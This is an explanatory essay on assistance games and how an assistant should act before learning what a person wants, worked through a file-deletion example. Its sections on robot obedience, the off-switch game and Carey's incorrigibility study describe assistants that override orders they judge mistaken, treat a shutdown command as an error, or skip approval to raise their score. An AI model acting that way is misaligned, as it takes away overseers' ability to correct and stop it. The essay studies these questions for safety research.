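# How an AI assistant or robot should act before it has learned what a person wants

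## The early period, and how it is modelled

A household robot, an email assistant or a language model with access to someone's files only partly knows what that person wants. It can learn more from what the person says, does and undoes, but this takes time and the work starts immediately. The early period, or learning transient, is the time before the assistant's estimate of the person's preferences has settled. Researchers have studied it mostly through a mathematical model called the assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at the start.

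For example, a person might type "clean up the project folder" to a new assistant. The folder holds a current report and a few dozen old drafts, which the person could want either deleted or archived. The assistant's preference estimate gives "delete" a probability of 0.8 and "archive" 0.2. The right action is worth 10 to the person. Deleting drafts the person wanted archived is worth −50, because the drafts are lost. Doing nothing is worth 0, and so is archiving drafts the person wanted deleted, since that only moves the clutter.

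| | The person wants deletion | The person wants an archive |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −50 |
| Archive | 0 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

A table like this is a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it. The assistant knows the table but not which column it is in. Deleting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2, against 0 for doing nothing and 2 for archiving. Deleting is therefore the worst of the three options, even though the reading that favours it is probably correct. It breaks even with doing nothing only when the probability of that reading reaches five in six.

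The reward function belongs to the person, and it can differ from any rule a designer writes. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, separates systems that fail at their stated objective from systems that pursue the wrong objective very well. A file assistant that earned a point for every file it removed would belong to the second group, because it would score highly by emptying the folder. An assistant that takes into account the possible difference between its rule and the person's reward function has at least a reason to hesitate before deleting anything.

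### How the estimate changes

The 0.8 and 0.2 are a prior, meaning the belief the assistant holds before it has seen this person do anything relevant. A designer with no information can give every goal equal weight. Shah's *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World* points to a better source for the prior. People have already been acting in the place where the assistant starts work, so the way they left things is evidence of what they want. For example, a subfolder named "archive" with last year's drafts in it should change the prior considerably.

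After that, the person's actions do the work. Suppose that before the assistant touches anything, the person opens one of the old drafts and reads it for a minute. The assistant needs a guess about how likely that is under each reading. Say that someone who wants the drafts deleted would do it one time in ten, and someone who wants them archived four times in ten. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

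| | Prior | Chance of opening a draft | Product | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| Archive | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.5 |

After one click, the assistant has gone from fairly confident to undecided, and the expected value of deleting has fallen from −2 to −20. If the person had instead dragged a draft to the bin, with a likelihood of 0.6 under "delete" and 0.05 under the alternative, the assistant's belief in "delete" would have risen to about 0.98 and the expected value of deleting to about 8.8.

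This whole calculation depends on the likelihoods, which amount to a model of the person. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) assumes that people are close to rational. The better an action serves the person's goal, the more probable it is, and a single constant sets how sharply the probability rises. If the constant is zero, every action is equally likely under every goal, so the assistant learns nothing however long it watches. If the constant is very large, the assistant treats even a slip of the mouse as near proof of whichever goal it happens to serve.

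The same click can also mean different things depending on what the person is trying to do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats this in general form by making the assistant's belief depend on both the action it saw and the person's whole policy, the rule by which they choose actions in every situation. A person who knows that the assistant is watching might open a draft to show that the drafts matter. If the likelihood of that click is 0.6 under "archive" and 0.02 under the alternative, the belief in "archive" goes to 0.88 instead of 0.5.

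The assistant also cannot learn a goal that its designer never listed, however long it watches. Suppose the person wants it to leave alone any draft that a colleague is still editing. If the designer did not list that goal, its prior probability is zero, and it stays zero because each update multiplies it by a likelihood. Fern and colleagues assume that the assistant starts with the full list of possible goals, and they concede that it is unclear how it could learn the list from observation.

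### The assistance game

In Fern and colleagues' version, each episode starts with the person picking a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to reach. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. The two take turns, one action each, and either may pass. All rewards count from the person's point of view. The person follows some fixed rule for choosing actions, which need not be a good one, and the assistant treats that rule as part of its surroundings.

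*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the person as a player in a game. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and a parameter, θ, that determines the person's reward function. Both players know the odds of the draw, but only the person sees θ. At each step, both players observe the state, choose an action and see what the other chose. Both receive the same reward. The designer decides what θ contains. In the folder example, it is either "delete" or "archive". *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests that for a coding assistant, it could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass.

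Because the person and the assistant share the reward, the person gains by teaching and the assistant gains by learning, even though the game specifies neither as a goal. In this model, the assistant's policy takes past states and actions as inputs, but not the reward. This seems realistic for office work. An assistant that deletes the wrong drafts doesn't see a score of −50 when it does so, and the person only finds out in March, when they look for one of the drafts.

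Each action therefore earns reward now and gives the other player information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A person can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are slightly better. If the person considers only their own turn, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot takes this for a strong preference and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.1. The person does better to conceal a mild preference for staples whenever 92 × (1 − θ) is less than 51, that is, for any θ between 41/92 (about 0.45) and one half.

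The assistant can also learn from how people react to its actions. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that helps build houses in the video game Minecraft. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. In one of their illustrations, the assistant builds the walls too high, the person breaks a single block, and the assistant works out the intended height and removes the other extra blocks. The mistake helped the assistant learn what the person wanted, and it was acceptable because the blocks could be removed.

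The basic model assumes that people know what they want from the outset. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) instead studies people who are still finding out, by trying things and seeing how they like them. For example, someone who has never needed an old draft may have no settled view on keeping them. Past analysis also assumed that both players could see the whole state of the world, an assumption that *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) drops. Someone who has forgotten what is in the folder can give honest instructions and still be a poor guide to it.

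### A decision problem with a hidden part

Mathematicians call a problem like the assistant's a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The situation at any moment has two parts: the contents of the folder, which the assistant can see, and what the person wants, which it cannot. The value of an action depends on both. Fern and colleagues describe this as a set of ordinary decision problems, one per goal, that look identical to the assistant. The assistant faces one of them but doesn't know which.

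Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the assistant does not need a complete record of what the person has done. There is an optimal pair of policies in which both players' choices depend only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ. In the folder example, the state is the list of files and the belief is the number 0.8. When planning, the assistant considers how each action will affect both the files and its belief, since a more accurate belief improves later choices.

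The proof treats the two players as if a coordinator had given them both a joint plan in advance. This is a limitation acknowledged in the paper, because nobody can program the person. In practice, a designer usually picks a fixed model of how people behave and looks for the assistant that performs best under that model. How well the assistant works then depends on how closely the model matches the person it is helping.

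### Why not learn first and act afterwards?

One obvious way to avoid acting in ignorance is to finish learning before starting to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this arrangement as a special case of their game, with a learning phase followed by a deployment phase. The person first gives a demonstration, and then the robot works alone. Because it receives no further evidence during deployment, it does best to act as if θ were equal to its average value under the robot's belief. If the demonstration has narrowed θ to between 0 and 1/3, with every value equally likely, the robot acts as if θ were 1/6.

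Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, follows a similar order. People rate answers, a program learns a reward function from the ratings, and training then pushes the model towards answers that score well. Laidlaw and colleagues object that this gives the model no reason to stay uncertain about the user in front of it, and that training for highly rated single replies discourages clarifying questions. In the folder example, ratings from thousands of strangers can show what people usually mean by "clean up", and so supply the 0.8, but they can't show which kind of person this user is.

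An assistant often has to act before it has finished learning what a person wants. Fern and colleagues expect developers to deploy an assistant to many users it has never met, and in their model the goal is new in every episode, so the assistant has something to learn with each request, even from a familiar user. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Dylan Hadfield-Menell remarked that only academics collect their data, stop, and then run the system on a test set; outside the laboratory, data keep arriving while the system is in use, and designers often have to get the details right the first time. Some evidence also appears only after the assistant does something the person can react to. Waiting for certainty delays help as well, so a messy folder, for example, stays messy in the meantime. The delay is easier to accept if the assistant knows when it will learn the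 true goal. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses this case, which is called delayed specification.

### Regret, and harm along the way

Regret measures how much worse the assistant does while learning than a chosen benchmark would have done. Fern and colleagues use an oracle as the benchmark, which is an assistant that knows the goal from the start. In the folder example, the oracle always earns 10, so a wrong deletion has a regret of 60 and doing nothing has a regret of 10. At the starting belief of 0.8, the expected regret is 12 for deleting, 10 for doing nothing and 8 for archiving.

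What low regret implies about an assistant's behaviour depends on how regret is measured. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves how fast regret can shrink over many rounds. It compares the total reward of the person and assistant with a set fraction of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. If the person has more possible wishes than ways to signal them, even that best pair will sometimes get things wrong, so low regret does not rule out mistakes. In their robot navigation experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute regret from the policy the robot adopts after the demonstration. The person steers during the demonstration, so the robot has no chance to do damage before measurement starts. This is a sound way to compare teaching methods, but it measures final rather than early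 performance.

The two can differ widely. An assistant might wrongly delete the drafts on its first request and handle the next 99 perfectly. Its total regret is 60, or 0.6 per request, and if it makes no more mistakes, the average falls to 0.06 after a thousand requests. Anyone who looks at the average, or at the last hundred requests, will conclude that the method works. In a sense it does, because the assistant ended up right about what the person wants, but the person has still lost the drafts.

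An assistant that does nothing on its first six requests and is perfect from then on also has a total regret of 60. If −50 correctly reflects what the drafts were worth, the person should be indifferent between the two assistants, and some people would be. But the −50 is the designer's guess, and it covers only the loss within a single request. If three later requests turn out to need those drafts, the actual loss is larger than the table shows.

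How much this matters depends on how much harm a wrong guess can do. Much of the theory in Fern and colleagues assumes that the helper's mistakes are harmless. A doorman who opens the wrong door, or a desktop program that suggests the wrong shortcut, leaves the person no worse off than with no helper, so early errors are only missed chances to help. That assumption roughly holds for an assistant that offers to delete the drafts, but not for one that deletes them.

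With 0.8 as its best estimate, the assistant can follow the instruction as it understands it, or wait for the person to approve. It can archive the drafts, which keeps the person's options open. It can ask a question if the value of information (how much the answer is likely to improve the next decision) justifies the interruption. Or it can proceed on its own estimate and check less often as that estimate becomes more certain.

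## Following an instruction and waiting for approval

In the folder example, the person's instruction, "clean up the project folder", does not say which actions to take. The assistant has to infer from it what the person wants, then either act on that interpretation or propose a plan to the person first.

### The instruction as evidence

People who state a goal usually have particular situations in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a stated goal is good evidence of what the person wants in those situations and poor evidence of what they want in any others. Suppose the person was thinking of one report and some old drafts, and forgot that the folder also holds a signed contract. They would have typed the same instruction whether or not they cared about the contract, so the instruction gives the assistant no evidence of whether they do.

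In the paper, the instruction is a reward function, called the proxy, that a designer writes and tries out in a training environment. The designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to good behaviour in training, as judged by the true reward. The probability of choosing a proxy is proportional to exp(βV), where V is the true value of the behaviour it produces in training and β is the designer's skill. The robot uses this model to work backwards from the proxy to a belief about the true reward. If two reward functions would have led to the same behaviour in training, the proxy gives the robot no reason to prefer one to the other.

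In the experiment, a designer wants a robot to reach a target on a simulated grid map quickly and stay off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which the designer never considered. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how many runs touched lava. In the simplest version, the robot can recognise lava, but the proxy reward gives it an arbitrary weight. A robot that takes the proxy literally may drive through the lava. A robot that infers the true reward treats the weight as unknown, because no value would have changed the robot's behaviour in training, and goes round the lava.

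In a harder version, the terrain is unlabeled, and the robot sees only 50 numbers for each cell. The designer fits the proxy either directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, or to the output of a classifier whose only labels are dirt, grass and target. When the proxy was fitted directly, the inferring robot still avoided lava. Both robots did worse with the classifier, partly because the classifier could label a lava cell as the target.

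The robot also needs to plan cautiously, because acting on the average of its belief would ignore its uncertainty. It draws a set of possible reward functions from its belief and picks the path with the best worst case. In the folder example, the worst case is −50 for deleting and 0 for archiving, so this rule rejects deletion even when the assistant is 95% sure that the person wants it. But the result depends on how many possibilities the assistant draws. With ten draws at 95% confidence, there is about a 60% chance that all ten are "delete", which leaves the −50 outcome out of the comparison.

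The paper acknowledges that this kind of caution has a drawback, since the robot avoids a pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. As with any list of possible goals, the candidates must include the true reward or something close to it. A file assistant could sensibly apply the idea by treating the instruction as covering the drafts and leaving the contract alone until it learns more.

### Why a robot might disobey

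An order can also be clear but mistaken. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine that always does what people ask may be unsafe. They add that machines can be wrong too, so people sometimes should not accept a refusal.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this trade-off with a model of supervision. At each step, the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. As in other assistance games, only the person knows θ, which here is a set of weights on the features of each action, such as how many files it removes or how long it takes. The reward is the weighted sum of these features. The person is more likely to give better orders, but sometimes gives a bad one. For most of the paper, each step is independent of the one before, so a mistake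 never makes the next step harder.

Milli and colleagues define a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows the order. Its autonomy advantage is how much more reward it earns, on average, than it would by following the order. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero.

For example, suppose someone always wants old drafts archived, but clicks "delete" by mistake one time in ten. Archiving a draft is worth 10 and deleting it is worth −50. An assistant that always obeys averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4 per request. An assistant that has worked out what the person wants and ignores the mistakes averages 10, so its autonomy advantage is 6 and its obedience is 0.9. If the person makes the mistake one time in five, always obeying averages −2 and the autonomy advantage rises to 12.

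The paper proves that, in general, a robot with a correct model of the person does best by acting on the average value of θ under its belief, and that its expected reward is never lower than if it always obeyed. Such a robot obeys every order only if the person never errs. As it learns, the share of orders it obeys approaches the share that are right. When the person makes more mistakes, the robot can gain more over always obeying, but each order is weaker evidence, so the gain takes longer to appear. In the folder example, an order makes the odds that the person wants the ordered action nine times as high if one order in ten is a slip, but only four times as high if one in five is.

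The model also assumes that θ never changes. Suppose an assistant starts with a belief of 0.8 in "delete" and expects one order in ten to be a mistake. After three orders to archive and then one to delete, its belief in "delete" is about 0.05, so it archives again. This is right if the last order was a mistake, but wrong if the person has changed their mind or wants this folder treated differently from the others.

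### The first order

Early on, the robot has seen few orders, and its prior can outweigh them. Suppose an assistant starts out 99% sure that people want drafts deleted, and its first user orders it to archive them. If it expects one order in ten to be a mistake, it is still about 92% sure that the user wants the drafts deleted. Deleting then has an expected value of 5, against 0.8 for archiving, so the assistant deletes the drafts despite the order.

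Milli and colleagues suggest maximum likelihood as an alternative. The robot picks the θ that makes the orders so far most probable, and ignores the prior. After a single order, this will be a θ under which that order was the best choice, so the robot carries it out. They prove that if any robot that optimises an estimate of θ would follow the first order, the maximum-likelihood robot would too. (The proof caps the size of θ. Without a cap, larger weights make the order ever more probable, and there is no maximum.)

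The exception is an order to take an action that isn't the best choice under any weights θ. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights, the first or third action is at least as good as the second, so a robot that optimises an estimate of θ has no reason to choose the second.

Another practical benefit of maximum likelihood is that the robot doesn't need to know how often people err. A wrong error rate scales all the estimated weights up or down together, so the ranking of actions stays the same. If the robot uses a prior, a wrong error rate can change the ranking, because the assumed rate determines how much weight the orders get against the prior.

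However, a maximum-likelihood robot acts on its best guess and ignores the chance that the guess is wrong. It follows a mistaken first order to delete something as readily as a correct one. The paper's simulations don't test this kind of danger, because they draw all weights and features from the same bell curve and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the next. Obeying a first order is therefore easiest to justify where a bad order does limited damage.

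### Missing features

These results assume that the robot's list of features is right. Milli and colleagues used a simulated person to test what happens when the robot has too few features or too many. Each step offers 10 actions, and the robot models 10 features by default. The simulation draws new weights from a standard normal distribution at the start of each episode, and new feature values at every step. The person's noise parameter is 2, where 0 would mean perfect orders and very large values would mean random ones.

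A robot with missing features obeys less than it should, and can do worse than one that obeys blindly. For example, an assistant with no feature for "a colleague is editing this" can't find a reason for an order to leave such a draft alone, and may treat the order as a mistake. Extra features give the robot more ways to explain an order, so it obeys more than it would with the correct list. After enough orders, it learns that the irrelevant features have no weight, and it still reaches the full autonomy advantage. A designer who is unsure whether people care about something should therefore include it as a feature.

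The paper also proposes a test for missing features, which builds on the first-order result. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, works out what it would have done if it had seen only that order. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always have picked the action the person ordered. If the robot's choices match only seven of the ten orders, for example, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying indefinitely. If they match nearly all of them, it starts to act on its own estimate of what the person wants. In the simulations, this robot earned more than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and did as well when none were.

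*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that the test misses. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games.) Suppose the assistant records both "move to archive" and "move to bin" as "remove from folder". The person archives drafts ten times, and the assistant records ten removals, exactly as it predicted. It passes the test and starts moving drafts to the bin on its own. The test can only compare orders as the assistant records them, so someone has to check separately that the records distinguish the actions that matter.

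### Proposing an action and waiting

Besides obeying or disobeying, the assistant can announce what it intends to do and wait for approval. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this choice. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

In the folder example, acting means deleting the drafts, and switching off means leaving the folder alone. Proposing means showing a message such as "Delete these drafts?" with buttons to approve or cancel. If the person never makes a mistake, they approve when they want the drafts deleted and cancel otherwise.

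| | The person wants deletion (0.8) | The person wants an archive (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 10 | −50 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose deletion | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Proposing keeps the benefit of a correct deletion and removes the harm of a wrong one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, proposing is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The gain over the next-best option is the smaller of the expected benefit when the person wants the action (0.8 × 10 = 8) and the expected harm when they don't (0.2 × 50 = 10), so here it is 8. At 95% confidence, the two numbers are 9.5 and 2.5, and the gain falls to 2.5.

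The argument only works if the person's answer depends on what they want. If they approve every message without reading it, proposing the deletion is worth −2, the same as deleting at once. If the answer were random, proposing could never beat the better of acting and doing nothing.

Most people fall somewhere in between. Suppose the person misjudges the proposal with probability e, and then approves a deletion they don't want or cancels one they do. At the starting belief of 0.8, proposing is worth:

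0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−50) = 8 − 18e

Proposing deletion beats doing nothing as long as e is below about 0.44. But the original table also included archiving without asking, which is worth 2, and proposing deletion beats that only if e is below one third.

At a belief of 0.95, acting is worth 7 and proposing is worth 9.5 − 12e, so proposing wins only if e is below about 0.21. The limit falls quickly as the assistant becomes more confident:

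| Belief in "delete" | Delete at once | Propose deletion | Proposing beats deleting and doing nothing if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −2 | 8 − 18e | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 9 − 14e | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 7 | 9.5 − 12e | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 9.4 | 9.9 − 10.4e | 0.05 |

If an assistant is 99% confident in a proposal, a person who misjudges one proposal in ten is too unreliable to consult. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it is sometimes right for the assistant to act without consulting the person. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler can't judge its driving, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

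The type of error matters as well as the rate. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, let the robot hold any belief about how good the action is. They model an irrational person as someone who picks the worse option, which is the same kind of error that e represents in the folder example. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, call this model of error unrealistic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. In their model, the probability of approval rises smoothly with the value of the action, as 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the value and β is the amount of noise.

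If β is 10, the person has about a 27% chance of wrongly canceling a deletion worth 10, but less than a 1% chance of wrongly approving one worth −50. Proposing is worth about 5.8 at a belief of 0.8, which is far better than acting. At 0.95 it is worth 6.9, just below the 7 for acting, so the assistant acts without asking. It does so because the person might block a useful deletion, even though they would almost certainly block a harmful one. A designer who worries mainly about the −50 may want the assistant to ask anyway.

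Benavoli and colleagues add a reason why people can seem more error-prone than they are. Someone who has to pick between two options they can't compare may choose differently each time. This looks like irrationality to the assistant, so it has less reason to defer. For example, a person who sees only "approve" and "cancel" might cancel because they haven't decided yet.

### When a confident assistant is wrong

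The table assumes that the assistant's confidence is justified. If it isn't, the assistant may stop asking just when it most needs to. Carey shows this with a sign error. An action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. In 10% of cases, the assistant has a faulty reward function that turns the −50 into 54. The faulty assistant rates the risky action higher whatever the person wants, so no order can change its choice. In 5% of cases, the assistant is faulty and the action is harmful, which alone lowers the person's average payoff by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the person does worse on average than with no assistant.

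An off switch doesn't help if the assistant can ignore it. The assistant thinks the action is good under every possible goal, so it interprets the command to stop as a mistake. Carey then considers an assistant whose code forces it to stop on command. The person can now order the safe action and press the switch if the assistant does anything else, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But this protection fails if the assistant can find a route that avoids the point where the switch works. Carey therefore recommends a shutdown module that is small and simple enough to verify, and that works even if the rest of the system has errors. The assistant should also have no incentive to remove the module. For a file assistant, the equivalent might be a file system that refuses bulk deletions until the person confirms them.

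*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an assistant might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain of learning the person's actual preferences. Both are problems for the off-switch argument, which depends on the person's answer being useful information. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the person sometimes errs, the assistant stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what they want. A system that produces a single best prediction of the person's preferences, as standard neural networks do, doesn't model this uncertainty.

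Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested different levels of uncertainty in a version of their game where the robot receives a noisy signal of each customer's preferences. The average value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### Time and repeated requests

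The off-switch game also leaves out the effort of giving approval, which requires the person to stop, read and decide. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a hypothetical household robot that asks whether it should switch off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would rarely do anything unwanted, but it would need so much attention that nobody would use it.

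In the folder example, waiting for a reliable person's approval adds 2.5 to the expected value when the assistant is 95% sure that deleting is right, and 0.5 when it is 99% sure. If the effort of answering takes away 1, the assistant should ask when it is 95% sure and go ahead when it is 99% sure. At 99%, it would wrongly delete the drafts about once in every hundred such requests.

Freedman and Gleave also extend the game to many rounds. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action first, and the person switches it off. In a one-round game the robot would comply, but with 99 rounds left it does better to stay on and propose the other action. The person could reject an action only by switching the robot off, so Freedman and Gleave add a "wait" button, which stops the proposed action but lets the robot continue.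 If the person still switches it off, the robot has no incentive to refuse. A file assistant could have a similar button that cancels one deletion without ending the whole job.

A person can easily judge "delete this draft", but a plan with twenty steps and several branches is harder to check, so e is likely to be higher. Breaking the plan into small steps lowers the error rate but interrupts the person more often. Freedman and Gleave find some reassurance in how their robots fail. When these robots don't switch off as ordered, they typically pause or look for more information, and they are unlikely to carry out the action that the person has just rejected.

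### When the person and the assistant see different things

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows, plus their own preferences. But an assistant that has read every file in a folder may know things the person has forgotten. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) proves that in such cases, even a perfectly rational person can be better off with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking.

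An assistant can always defer without loss if the person already knows everything relevant that it knows, and it never needs to defer if it already knows everything relevant that the person knows. The decision is difficult when each knows something useful that the other doesn't. The person decides whether to approve a proposal using only what they can see, so they may reject an action that the assistant has good reason to think is right.

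An assistant's decision to ask can also be informative. If it always goes ahead when the files look unimportant, the person can infer from a request for approval that something in the folder looks important to the assistant. This works only if the assistant sometimes acts without asking and the person knows its policy.

More information never lowers the value of the best joint strategy, but it can make the assistant defer more or less often. Garber and colleagues give cases where the assistant defers less after the person becomes better informed, and others where it defers less after the two gain a limited way to exchange messages. The new information makes a better strategy possible, and that strategy may involve less waiting. If the assistant can tell the person everything it has seen, however, the best strategy can again be to defer every time. Garber and colleagues leave open how often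 more information reduces deferring in practice.

These results describe the best possible pair of strategies for a known reward function. Garber and colleagues warn that the function may leave out some of what the person cares about, so an assistant that avoids supervision to raise its score isn't necessarily serving them. The safer lesson for a builder is to put the relevant facts in the request. "Delete 36 drafts, including two that someone edited yesterday?" is easier to judge than "Delete 36 drafts?"

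### People who act in order to teach

People can choose actions that are easy to interpret, like opening a draft to show that it matters. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* examines when an assistant can learn a person's goal from a single action of this kind, and what can go wrong if the assistant ignores the possibility that the person chose the action to show their goal.

In the paper's example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. They have already stacked one block on another, and each will add one more. The low shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person knows which shape they want and moves first.

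A literal robot assumes that the person is only trying to build. Someone who wants the low shape must place a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can start with either position, so they choose the side half the time. Suppose the robot's prior for the low shape is 0.2. After it sees a block at the side, its belief rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top.

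More generally, if the robot starts with a probability b that the person wants the low shape, the person's first move can raise it to at most 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is less than one third. The paper calls this limit an inference ceiling. When b is less than one third, a person who wants the low shape has no first move that will get it. The robot responds to a block at the side by adding one on top, and to a block on top by adding one at the side, so either move produces the tall shape. Assuming that the person is more rational doesn't help, because the ceiling already assumes perfect play.

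A pragmatic robot assumes the person is choosing a move that will help it understand. Someone who wants the tall shape can avoid confusion by starting on top, since only the tall shape has a block there. A block at the side therefore signals the low shape. If the person follows this reasoning perfectly, the robot becomes certain after one move, whatever its prior. Signalling also doesn't hinder the task, because each signalling move puts a block where the person needs one anyway. The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal joint strategy if every goal has its own signal and no signal hinders the task.

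The evidence comes from mathematics and simulations of this block-building task, with no human participants. The certainty also depends on nearly perfect reasoning. If the prior is below one third and the person expects the literal robot to follow its best guess almost every time, one signal's advantage over another becomes exponentially small, and a little noise in the person's choice can hide it.

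Real people may not be trying to teach at all. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that in any game with a shared payoff, a pragmatic robot with a literal person does no better than a literal robot with a teaching person, and can do worse. The proof assumes that teaching helps, or at least doesn't hurt, when the robot is literal. The block example shows why the two mismatches differ. With a prior of 0.2 for the low shape and people who never slip, the chance of building the wrong shape is:

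| | The person teaches | The person just builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 0% | 40% |
| Literal robot | 20% | 20% |

The pragmatic robot misreads everyone who wants the tall shape and happens to start at the side. The literal robot fails everyone who wants the low shape and no one else. At these odds, the pragmatic robot makes fewer mistakes overall if more than half of people teach. If the prior for the low shape is only 0.05, almost nine in ten people would have to teach for the pragmatic robot to make fewer mistakes.

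Milli and Dragan also tested the two readings on data from 60 people who moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each of three colours was either safe or lost them 2 points. In one group, people earned points only for their own moves. In the other, they knew a learner would see their path and the learner's points would count towards their bonus. The researchers measured how often a robot correctly inferred which colours were safe. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did at least as well as the pragmatic one, although the difference was not statistically significant. A likely reason is that people vary in how much they teach. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference.

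*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* responds to this work by arguing that pragmatic robots give people more control, whether or not the robot's model of them is accurate. In the block example, this is true of anyone who knows how the robot will interpret their move, since they can get either shape. But someone who doesn't may get the wrong shape without understanding why. The experimental evidence favours a literal reading as the default for new users. Milli and Dragan suggest designers could instead make robots easier to teach, and that simpler robots may be better for this reason. A file assistant could, for example, tell its user that moving one draft to the archive will make it propose archiving the rest.

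## Acting in ways that keep the person's options open

An assistant that is unsure what a person wants can usually start on the part of the job that doesn't depend on the answer. In the folder example, the assistant has to tell the old drafts from the current report whether the person wants the drafts deleted or archived. It can list the drafts immediately and leave them where they are until it knows more.

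### Doing the shared part first

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, by Alexander Turner, Aseem Saxena and Prasad Tadepalli, gives two everyday examples of keeping options open. The staff of an empty restaurant can prepare for likely orders before they know what the first customer will want. An Uber driver without a passenger can wait within easy reach of several likely pick-ups.

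The shared part ends at the first step where the plausible goals call for different actions. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to stop near that step. They start from the common complaint that programmers accept a large block of suggested code, then spend time repairing the one part that the assistant based on a wrong assumption.

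The method needs only programs that people have already written. It cuts a program off at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of each piece of text the programmer wrote next. The assistant then trains on the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The running product is 0.95, 0.86, 0.77 and then 0.23, so the training example ends after the third piece. The model couldn't easily predict the fourth piece, so the assistant learns to leave that choice to the programmer.

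In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them at a 31% higher rate. They also deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted, which is probably the best sign that the assistant was stopping in the right places. The sample is small, but the results agree with the simulations, where a language model simulated the programmer and solved more than twice as many problems with this assistant as with the strongest baseline.

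Laidlaw and colleagues criticise autocomplete assistants for predicting users' actions instead of complementing them. Ellis and colleagues' assistant also predicts users' actions, so any improvement over autocomplete must come from where it stops.

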